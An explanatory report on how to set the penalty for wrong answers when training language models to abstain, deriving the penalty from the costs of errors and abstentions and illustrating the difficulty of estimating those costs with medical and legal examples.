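# Setting Abstention Penalties from the Costs of Errors in High-Stakes Domains

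## What is an abstention penalty, and why train a model with one?

An abstention penalty is the number of points that a language model loses in training for each wrong answer, on a scale where a correct answer earns one point and a reply such as "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers use it to teach a model when to abstain. If the penalty is zero, the model loses nothing by guessing, while a large penalty makes a guess worthwhile only when it is very likely to be right. The size of the penalty therefore determines how reliable an answer must be before the model gives it. In fields such as medicine and law, choosing the penalty means deciding which mistakes to accept.

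Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, can start fluconazole, a common antifungal. Fluconazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, so the correct answer is that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and that the doctor should monitor the patient's clotting and may need to lower the warfarin dose. The model could give that answer. It could also say, just as fluently, that the two drugs do not interact, and the patient could bleed. Or it could reply "I don't know" and suggest calling the pharmacist. Most scoring systems that developers use treat the false reassurance and the "I don't know" as equally bad.

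### Basic terms

A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by outputting "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those questions or, when some errors are worse than others, the average harm per answered question. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions and gets 4 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. A model can usually lower its selective risk by answering fewer questions, but one that answers none is useless even though it makes no errors.

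Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often one is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Likewise, if a well-calibrated model gives its answer about warfarin 90% confidence, about nine in ten of its answers at that confidence are correct.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model generates answers to a question, the program compares each one with the known solution and assigns it a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. This works well for multiple-choice medical exams, where the program only has to compare letters, but much less well for real consultations, where the right advice may be open to dispute.

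### Why ordinary grading favours a guess

In standard RLVR a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, and most benchmarks score models the same way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this scoring rewards guessing. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, while abstaining scores 0. Any answer with a non-zero chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Such an answer always exists if one of a finite list of plausible answers is correct, because their probabilities cannot all be zero. Guessing a stranger's birthday, for example, has an expected score of about 1/365. The paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and instructed to reply only if it knew.

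Their table of ten influential benchmarks, taken from mid-2025 leaderboards, shows how common this kind of grading is. Nine of the ten mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, where a software patch must pass a set of tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors gets a 5 or 6, so abstaining may still score below a partly false answer. The ten benchmarks are only a sample, and some other tests reward abstaining, but these were the ones that developers competed on.

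In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite making more than three times as many errors. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now abstained on only 1.5% of the questions. Its correct answers rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini, and its errors rose to 76.7%. This change would move GPT-5-mini up an accuracy leaderboard, even though it added about 56 wrong answers per hundred questions and only about 6 correct ones.

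The problem remains even when a model knows more. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no answer a model could find. Accuracy scores still reward guessing on these questions. Medicine has many of them, such as those that depend on a blood test nobody has ordered.

### The ternary reward and its threshold

The obvious remedy is to score a wrong answer lower than a blank. Some exams have long done this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The equivalent in training is a ternary reward, which gives the model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ (lambda) is the error penalty.

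The expected reward for answering is now

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining still earns 0, so answering pays exactly when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, that is, when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for λ gives the penalty that produces a desired threshold: λ = t/(1 − t). λ is also the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. With λ = 9, nine right answers offset one wrong one, so a model breaks even when it is right nine times in ten.

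| Error penalty λ | Confidence threshold t | Chance of error at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

(The 2025 paper pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, which is a slip. The 2026 paper has the correct figure, 3.)

If the model's answer about warfarin has an 80% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.6 at λ = 1 and 0.2 at λ = 3, so the model should answer in both cases. At λ = 9 the expected reward is −1, so it should abstain. The penalty rises steeply as the threshold nears certainty, and moving the threshold from 95% to 99% multiplies λ by more than five.

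Even a small penalty can reverse a ranking. On the SimpleQA figures from the ordinary run, GPT-5-mini outscores o4-mini once λ exceeds about 0.08. At λ = 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. Both scores are lower than the zero that a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question.

C. K. Chow published the underlying result in 1970, in a paper on pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule is that the best policy answers exactly when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties. The simplest form of that threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which applies when abstaining carries no penalty. The rule assumes the true probability is known, so a model that uses its own confidence instead needs that confidence to be calibrated. A model that attaches 90% confidence to answers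 that are right only 70% of the time will give them at λ = 9, and will lose 2 points per question on average.

### How the penalty acts during training

The model learns the threshold, if it learns one at all, through many small adjustments during training. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward for all the answers sampled for the same question. If a hard question gets three wrong replies and one "I don't know", binary rewards give all four 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. With λ = 1, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, which average −0.75. The abstention is above average, so training makes it more likely. If an easier question gets two correct replies, one wrong reply and one abstention, the average is +0.25, so training makes the abstention less likely. In general, the group average is positive, and training discourages abstention,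 exactly when the share of correct answers among the attempts exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is Chow's threshold.

*TruthRL* (2025) trains models with the ternary reward at λ = 1 and reports this pattern. The share of abstentions rose steadily over training in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in the other groups.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, let the developer choose the penalty λ. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, adds an instruction to each training question that permits "I don't know", extracts the final answer from the response, and applies the ternary reward. They suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts the thresholds at 50% and just over 99%. In their experiments, higher penalties generally led to fewer errors and more abstentions.

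Developers have other ways to teach abstention. R-Tuning builds training examples based on what a model appears to know and not know, and SaySelf trains a model to express its confidence more accurately. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews these methods alongside the ternary reward and concludes that earlier results do not settle which will help a particular model. Stating the penalty in the prompt would be simpler than training, but the frontier models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested rarely abstained even when told the penalty. The ternary reward has the particular advantage that its one adjustable number also has a meaning outside training, as the number of correct answers needed to offset one error.

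### Two meanings of the name

"Abstention penalty" usually refers to λ, the penalty on wrong answers that makes abstaining worthwhile, although it sounds like a penalty for abstaining. Some papers do penalize abstaining, however. Confusing the two conventions reverses the expected effect, because a higher λ makes a model more cautious and a higher penalty for abstaining makes it less cautious.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses the second convention, which is traditional in research on classifiers. A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of c, where c is between 0 and 0.5. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so it is better than abstaining when p exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2 the threshold is 80%, which corresponds to λ = 4. Kalai and colleagues describe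 a third convention, in which errors lose no points and abstaining earns partial credit. Giving 75% credit for "I don't know" has the same effect as deducting 3 points for an error. The three conventions are equivalent because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, does not change which choice is best.

Other papers fix the penalty for errors at 1 and adjust the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats that reward as a setting for the developer to choose. *TIAR* (2026) varies it with the model's success rate on each question, on the grounds that a fixed ternary reward treats all questions as equally difficult. This objection looks doubtful if the reward is meant to reflect the harm errors cause. Difficulty already enters the calculation through p, since the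 model is less likely to be right on a harder question. The threshold should change with the consequences of an error, which can be serious even when the question is easy.

### Where the number should come from

A natural way to set λ is to estimate how much harm errors do. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harms, but they reject this approach as "impractical" because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. In the warfarin question, for example, the same false reassurance could do little damage if a pharmacist spots it, lose a student a mark in a revision quiz, or send a patient at home to hospital.

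Their 2026 paper describes the value of a response as subjective and dependent on context. It notes that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer first, abstaining second and a wrong answer last. This ranking barely narrows the choice of λ or threshold, since any λ greater than zero satisfies it, and so does any threshold between 0% and 100%.

Kalai and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stating the threshold in the instructions for each test question. The exact value then matters little, and could even be random, because the test measures whether a model adapts to whatever threshold it is given. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it doesn't help a developer who must choose one fixed penalty before training a medical model.

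In the November 2025 version of *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi and colleagues list as a limitation that choosing a suitable penalty takes domain expertise about the costs of errors, which may be hard to estimate precisely. A later version calls the choice empirical and advises developers to look at error rates, abstention rates and the reward in deployment. But computing that reward already requires a judgment about how bad errors are. Even if trial runs show that raising λ from 3 to 9 removes, say, ten wrong answers and adds sixty abstentions, someone who knows the field still has to judge whether that is a good trade.

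## How is the penalty calculated from the costs?

The calculation needs three figures: V, the value of a correct answer; L, the cost of a wrong one; and A, the abstention cost, which is the real-world loss when the model does not answer, such as a delay or an hour of a specialist's time. Any unit works, such as dollars or days in hospital, as long as all three figures use it and are measured from the same baseline.

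### The general formula

Let q be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then has an average value of

qV − (1 − q)L,

while abstaining has a value of −A. Answering is better when qV − (1 − q)L > −A. Gathering the terms that contain q gives q(V + L) > L − A, so answering pays when

q > (L − A)/(V + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. To get the error penalty, the developer rescales the three values so that abstaining scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1. Adding A to each value gives V + A for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −(L − A) for a wrong answer. Dividing by V + A then gives 1, 0 and −λ, where

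λ = (L − A)/(V + A).

Neither step changes which choice is best, and putting this λ into λ/(1 + λ) gives back the threshold above.

The numerator is how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the denominator is how much better a correct answer is than no answer. The developer only needs the ratio between them. In the trial run, raising λ from 3 to 9 removed ten wrong answers and added sixty abstentions, so the other fifty abstentions must have replaced correct answers. The change gains 10(L − A) and loses 50(V + A), so it is worthwhile only if the true λ is above 5.

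*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states Chow's rule in an equivalent form that uses only costs. It divides the extra cost of rejecting a case, compared with classifying it correctly, by the extra cost of misclassifying it. In this report's notation, the result is (V + A)/(V + L), the highest chance of error at which answering is no worse on average than abstaining.

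The penalty λ depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one, both measured relative to abstaining. Multiplying V, L and A by ten therefore leaves λ unchanged, so high stakes alone do not justify a high penalty. If a patient will probably die without treatment, abstaining may be almost as harmful as choosing the wrong treatment. L − A is then small, and even a low-confidence answer can be the best option.

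The formula also has two limits. If abstaining costs at least as much as an error, λ is zero or negative and the model should always answer. If abstaining were better than a correct answer, the model should never answer. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, express the same limits using a rejection cost ρ, on a scale where a correct classification costs 0 and an error costs 1. The model has a real choice only when ρ is between 0 and 1. The range is narrower for multiple-choice questions. The most likely of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a calibrated model never gains by abstaining when the penalty is 1/3 or less.

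### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a correct answer to the question about warfarin and fluconazole is worth 100 units and a wrong one costs 2,000. The penalty also depends on what happens after the model abstains. If a pharmacist is at the next desk, abstaining may cost nothing. If it leads to a phone call that holds up the clinic, it might cost 50. In a rural clinic at night, with nobody to ask and an infection that needs treatment, it might cost 300.

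| Abstention cost A | Error penalty λ | Confidence threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 95.2% |
| 50 | 13 | 92.9% |
| 300 | 4.25 | 81.0% |

The cost of an error is the same in every row, but the penalty in the top row is almost five times the penalty in the bottom row. For λ to rise back to 20 in the rural clinic, a wrong answer would have to cost 8,300 instead of 2,000. A developer who considers only the harm from errors can therefore get the penalty badly wrong.

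An answer with an 88% chance of being right has an average value of 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 2,000 = −152. The model should withhold it when abstaining has a value of 0 or −50, but give it in the rural clinic, where abstaining has a value of −300 and so does more harm on average than answering.

It is easy to count the abstention cost twice. Suppose that A is 50 and a hospital measures the benefit of a correct answer relative to getting no answer. The result is 150, which already includes the 50 units saved by not abstaining. Measured the same way, the harm of an error is 1,950, so the penalty is 1,950/150 = 13. Someone who enters 150 as V, 1,950 as L and 50 as A will instead get 1,900/200 = 9.5, which lowers the threshold from 92.9% to 90.5%.

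### What the formula assumes

The formula, like the simpler version of Chow's rule, assumes that q is known. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, such probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, cite work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates had large errors.

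This requirement is a little weaker than it looks because, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, the rule depends only on whether q is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, an answer with an 88% chance of being right is treated the same as one with a 96% chance. This helps less when thresholds are high and close together. In the worked example, raising A from 0 to 50 changes the decision only for answers with a 92.9% to 95.2% chance of being right. A more exact estimate of A will do little good if the model cannot distinguish those answers from the rest.

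The formula also assumes that costs add up from one question to the next. But a hundred abstentions in one morning may cost more than a hundred times as much as one, because the same pharmacist has to deal with them all. Errors can also have effects that outlast the question. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that one confident falsehood can destroy trust that no amount of later accuracy will restore. Taken literally, this would make λ infinite, and the model should answer only when it is certain. Setting a finite penalty means assuming that the cost of lost trust is limited.

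Finally, the formula compares averages, so it assumes indifference to risk. In the rural clinic, the answer with an 88% chance of being right has a better average value than abstaining (−152 against −300), but it also carries a 12% chance of losing 2,000. A cautious hospital might prefer the certain loss of 300. The simplest way to allow for this is to give the bad outcome more weight. If the hospital counts the loss of 2,000 as 4,000, the threshold rises from 81.0% to 90.2% and the model should abstain. The penalty then reflects both the harm and the hospital's attitude to risk, so two hospitals with the same patients could reasonably choose different values.

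### When some errors are worse than others

So far L has stood for every wrong answer, but wrong answers about warfarin differ in how much harm they do. False reassurance can lead to a haemorrhage, while a false alarm about an interaction that does not exist leads to some unnecessary blood tests. Kalai and colleagues mention a similar example, elevator signs, where overestimating the capacity is a dangerous mistake.

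A loss matrix lists a cost for each combination of truth and response. In the matrix below, a false alarm costs 200, abstaining costs 50, and negative numbers are benefits.

| | Model warns of an interaction | Model abstains | Model says the drugs are safe together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drugs interact | −100 | 50 | 2,000 |
| The drugs do not interact | 200 | 50 | −100 |

The best response is the one with the lowest average cost, given the probability of each row. The general formula applies to each column separately. For a warning, L is 200, so λ = (200 − 50)/(100 + 50) = 1 and the threshold is 50%. For a reassurance, L is 2,000, so λ = 13 and the threshold is 92.9%. A model that is 80% sure of its answer should give it if it is a warning and abstain if it is a reassurance. The model should abstain whenever the chance of an interaction is between about 7% and 50%. With a single penalty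 of 13 for both errors, the model would also withhold warnings that had an 80% or 90% chance of being right.

Sousa and Cardoso use such a matrix for classifiers that sort items into two classes and send doubtful ones to a person, as a bank might do with loan applications. Their general version also lets the cost of abstaining depend on the true class. This suits the drug question because a doctor who gets no answer may prescribe anyway, which is worse if the drugs interact. If abstaining costs 200 when they interact and 50 when they do not, the threshold for a warning falls from 50% to 33%. For most purposes, Sousa and Cardoso simplify the matrix to one cost for all errors and one for all abstentions, so again only the ratio of the two costs matters.

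Even a single value of L is usually an average over different errors. Suppose that nine out of ten wrong answers about a dose are slightly off and cost 200, while the tenth is a large overdose and costs 18,200. The average is 2,000, and with V = 100 and A = 50 the penalty is 13, as before. If overdoses make up two in ten errors on another set of questions, the average rises to 3,800 and the penalty to 25, even if the model is right just as often on both sets.

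In training, the loss matrix becomes a reward with more than three values. For the drug question, these would be +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a false alarm and −13 for false reassurance. The program that assigns the reward must distinguish the two kinds of error. An ordinary multiple-choice answer key marks only the right letter, so all wrong answers count equally. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their framework, which has only the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know". For longer responses such as biographies, they suggest it would be natural to measure degrees of hallucination by the number of false statements.

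### Why one penalty for a whole domain misleads

Chow's rule allows the threshold to differ between questions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of rejecting as c(x), which can differ for every case x, and the threshold becomes 1 − c(x). Developers who choose one λ for all medical questions are simplifying.

Suppose that half the questions a drug-information service receives are about minor matters, such as whether a tablet is easier to swallow with food, and call for λ = 1. The other half are about dangerous interactions and call for λ = 19. If the service applies the average penalty of 10 to every question, the threshold is 90.9%. The model will then withhold answers to minor questions when they have a 50% to 91% chance of being right, although it should give them. It will also answer questions about dangerous interactions when it has a 91% to 95% chance of being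 right, although it should abstain.

A single penalty can still be a sensible compromise if the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. Even then, averaging the penalties works only when a correct answer is better than silence by the same amount in both groups. Suppose it is better by 100 on a minor question and by 400 on a dangerous one. An error is then worse than silence by 100 and 7,600, respectively. The right penalty for the mixture is the total harm divided by the total benefit, 7,700/500 = 15.4. Averaging the penalties gives 10, and averaging the thresholds gives 72.5%, or a λ of about 2.6. "The average penalty for the domain" could mean any of these three values.

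Usually, though, the wording of a question reveals something about the stakes. A developer could sort the training questions by how severe an error would be and give each group its own penalty, so the model could learn which questions call for more caution. Kalai and colleagues note that tests with unstated penalties suited to each context could measure whether models can judge the severity of errors. They add that assessing different harms is challenging. The same difficulty makes it hard to sort the training questions.

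### Penalties proposed in research papers

The penalties in the research literature are mostly round numbers. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues called 50%, 75% and 90% "natural values" for the threshold. In 2026, they tested four frontier models with the matching penalties of 1, 3 and 9, and with a penalty of 0. They derived none of these values from cost data, because a test that states its penalties doesn't need it.

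The 2026 paper also discusses the "net score", which Anthropic used in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. This score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so λ is 1. Kalai and colleagues consider it arguably better than plain accuracy, but object that the 50% confidence threshold it implies does not suit every situation. *TruthRL* uses the same penalty in training. Setting λ to 1 assumes that a wrong answer is exactly as much worse than silence as a correct answer is better, which may be true in a pub quiz but is hard to believe for questions about warfarin.

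Mohamadi and colleagues come closest to proposing a penalty for a high-stakes field. They describe λ as an interpretable setting for each domain that should also reflect the cost of checking answers. However, their November 2025 paper suggests λ = 100 for medical diagnosis in one place and λ = 10 in another. The smaller penalty lowers the threshold to 90.9%, so the model may accept about nine times the chance of error. They justify λ = 100 only by calling diagnostic errors catastrophic, and λ = 1 for homework only by calling mistakes there tolerable. They give no data on the cost of either kind of error.

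We can work backwards from a penalty to the cost of an error. If a correct diagnosis is worth 100 and abstaining costs 50, λ = 10 implies that a wrong diagnosis costs 1,550, and λ = 100 implies that it costs 15,050. In the worked example, where an error costs 2,000, λ could exceed 20 only if abstaining were beneficial. Even within medical diagnosis, a penalty of 100 may be right for a missed heart attack but is much harder to defend for a mild rash that the doctor will look at again next week. Mohamadi and colleagues used penalties no higher than 10 in the medical training runs they added in a later version, and the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on almost every question.

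These numbers are best read as illustrations. Research on classifiers faced the same shortage of data long before language models. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* notes that the necessary cost information is "usually unknown in practical applications". Condessa and colleagues write that a cost function is the ideal measure of performance where one exists, but that designing one for each problem might not be feasible.

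They also identify comparisons that do not depend on the exact costs, as long as an error is at least as bad as an abstention and an abstention is at least as bad as a correct answer. Suppose two models are given the same questions. If they abstain equally often, the one with more correct answers is better. If they give equally many correct answers, the one that abstains more is better, because it makes fewer errors. If they make equally many errors, the one that abstains less is better. The ranking does depend on the exact costs when one model gives both more correct answers and more wrong ones, as o4-mini did compared with GPT-5-mini.

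## Why is the cost of a wrong answer hard to estimate?

To choose between two such models, or to set λ for either, a developer needs to estimate the cost of a wrong answer, L, which is the average harm per wrong answer for a particular model and its users. Judges fine lawyers who cite invented cases, insurers sell cover against AI errors, and researchers ask doctors to grade bad medical advice. The resulting figures are useful, but each measures something narrower than L.

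### Rare errors can dominate the average

Suppose a model makes 10,000 errors. Of these, 9,900 cost $100 each, 99 cost $10,000 each and one costs $5 million. The total is $6.98 million, so the average error costs $698. A developer who cannot trace all 10,000 investigates a random sample of 200. That sample has a 98% chance of missing the $5 million error, and the average error in samples that miss it costs about $198. If a correct answer is worth $50 and abstaining costs nothing, λ is L/V. Using the sample average instead of the true average therefore lowers λ from 14 to 4 and the threshold from 93% to 80%.

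About 13% of samples contain only $100 errors, which gives a λ of 2. One sample in fifty includes the $5 million error, and these samples give an average cost of about $25,000 and a λ of about 500. Hardly any sample gives a value near 14. Collecting more data helps slowly, because a 95% chance of finding the largest error requires tracing 9,500 of the 10,000 errors.

Real losses vary even more widely. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a passenger false information. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used deepfakes of its executives. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI Overviews, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Only the Air Canada and Google cases involve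 an alleged wrong answer, although CSIS treats all four as the same kind of failure, a system confidently generating false content.

The Google claim is also unproven. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state attorney general had sued it, and that this cost it $25 million in sales in 2024. If so, this one error did as much financial damage as roughly 40,000 errors like Air Canada's. A developer who had studied a few hundred ordinary chatbot mistakes would have had no reason to expect a loss that large.

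Insurance does not fill this gap, because available policies target smaller losses. Munich Re's *aiSure*, a policy against errors by AI models, is meant for "high frequency, low severity events" that add up. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026, reports a $50 million limit on Munich Re's cover for such errors. A premium for this kind of policy may be quite informative about the $100 errors, but it does not reflect losses above the limit.

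### An error does harm only if someone acts on it

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where clinicians could click a button to get advice on the patient in front of them from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. They judged that 115 of the model's responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations, rating 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. Clinicians appeared to follow this advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

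The count of harmful errors is 115, 67 or zero, depending on how far the developer traces their consequences. Suppose a harmful recommendation costs $1,000 if the clinician follows it, even partly, and nothing if the clinician ignores it. Clinicians followed 67 of the 115, so the average cost is $583. If they came to trust the model more and followed 90%, the average would rise to $900. If abstaining costs nothing, λ would then rise by more than half, even though the model had not changed.

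Use of the tool rose quickly. In July 2024 none of the 16 clinics used it in more than 54% of consultations, but by September seven used it in more than 60%. Higher use does not necessarily mean more trust, and trust can also fall. In a parallel study, clinicians at these clinics reported losing confidence when the advice did not fit local practice. A cost measured in the first month of use may therefore be too high or too low by the third.

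Observing no harmed patients also leaves the cost of an error uncertain. If none of 67 followed errors leads to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. If a harmed patient represents a loss of $100,000, harm could add anywhere from nothing to about $4,000 to the average cost of each followed error.

Several lawyers can review a brief without catching an error. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case from December 2025 in which a court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000. The partner had used ChatGPT to draft text that cited a nonexistent case. She told the court she knew that other partners would review the brief. They did, but the lead lawyer said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The opposing side found the error. A developer who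 assumed that a second lawyer would catch invented citations would have set L too low for this firm.

Many people have no lawyer to check an AI's citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that courts see people who represent themselves as the least able to detect invented citations. These litigants have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make up cases. The same invented case might take a careful law firm a few minutes to catch but cause someone without a lawyer to lose the lawsuit.

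### Most consequences go unrecorded

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, is the best-known record of AI errors in law. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It is not meant to count fake citations that nobody noticed.

The database grew from about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. The increase could come from more errors, more lawyers using AI or more opponents checking for errors. Vaquill warns against treating the count as an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings written with AI went unchallenged. Without that number, a developer can't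 work out the average cost of an error, even if the database recorded every fine correctly.

Errors can also take a long time to appear in the record. Law&Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI* describes how Oregon lawyer Bill Ghiorso filed a brief with at least 15 invented citations in November 2024. The opposing lawyers told him about them in April 2025, but he did nothing. The court demanded an explanation in November 2025, a year after the filing. By then, the developer had probably replaced the model that produced the citations.

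Medicine has even less direct evidence. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a research review, found many more studies of whether AI health advice is accurate than of whether it harms anyone, and no direct evidence on how often wrong advice leads to delayed treatment, hospital admission or death.

Researchers therefore ask doctors to grade how much harm an answer could do. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) is a benchmark built on 12,747 expert annotations of 4,249 options for managing patients, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, following the recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so the figure mainly reflects missing advice rather than wrong answers. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites another evaluation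 in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. Both results show how often answers could do harm, but to calculate L from them, a developer would also need to know how often the harm happens and what it costs.

Some graders try to rate the likelihood of harm separately from its extent. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a model's advice on breathing support in 20 cases and found errors in 11. They rated the likelihood of harm as low in seven cases, medium in three and high in one. They rated the possible extent of harm as severe or fatal in two, mild or moderate in five and none in four. But the average cost of an error, L, depends on how the two ratings combine in each case. For illustration, suppose low, medium and high mean chances of 10%, 50%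 and 90%, and severe or fatal harm counts as 100 points and mild or moderate harm as 10. If the errors most likely to cause harm are also the most severe, the expected harm from the 11 errors is 153 points. If the four errors rated medium or high for likelihood are the four rated as harmless, it is 25. The published totals are compatible with both, so L could differ by a factor of six.

Expert grading is slow. *No-Harm-Jury* instead uses a panel of language models, which produced 99,715 scores for 2,849 medical answers. However, it also cites research in which different models barely agreed on absolute harm scores, even though each model's own scores were consistent. Agreement between models was 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such scores might still help rank answers, but they are a poor basis for L, which depends on how bad an error is and not only on whether it is worse than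 another.

Estimating the cost of a wrong answer requires comparing the outcome, however well documented, with what would have happened otherwise. The Kenyan study had no control group to provide that comparison. There were already safety concerns about the clinicians' own notes in 547 of the 1,469 records (37%) before they consulted the model. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the major concerns about the model's advice, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the notes. In those cases, the clinician would probably have gone ahead with the same treatment if the model had abstained. The patient might be badly harmed, but L − A, which the formula uses, would be close to zero.

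A randomised trial could measure this difference directly by letting the model advise on some patients and not on others. Agweyu and colleagues report that such a trial is under way in Kenya. The trial should give a better estimate of the model's overall effect, but a trial large enough to detect common harms can still be too small to detect the rare ones that account for most of the average harm.

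### Harms come in different units

A wrong answer about warfarin may cause a bleed, while abstaining may take ten minutes of a pharmacist's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the cost of abstaining is hard to set when it has different physical units from the cost of an error. The formula needs a common unit, and converting bleeds and minutes into one involves a value judgment.

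Evaluators who don't decide how bad each error is still weigh the errors through their choice of metric. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give the example of prostate cancer screening. A missed cancer can lead to death, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, which Flores and colleagues show amounts to treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death. It is half rather than equal because a man whose cancer is found also risks the side effects of treatment. They add that patients weigh these outcomes differently, so no single ratio suits them all.

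Governments use two main tools for such conversions. One, the value of a statistical life, is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses this value for 2024. It describes small risks spread over many people and is not meant as the price of a particular person's life.

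Official values of a statistical life differ between agencies and change over time. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2022 was $12.5 million. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.5 million in 2024 prices before any adjustment for rising incomes. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain.

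The other tool is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. A stroke that lowers a patient's quality of life from 0.9 to 0.6 for ten years causes a loss of 3 QALYs. QALYs let us compare a stroke with a death, but converting them into money requires a monetary value for each QALY. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, uses $100,000 to $150,000. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise its health service's range from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. US law bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

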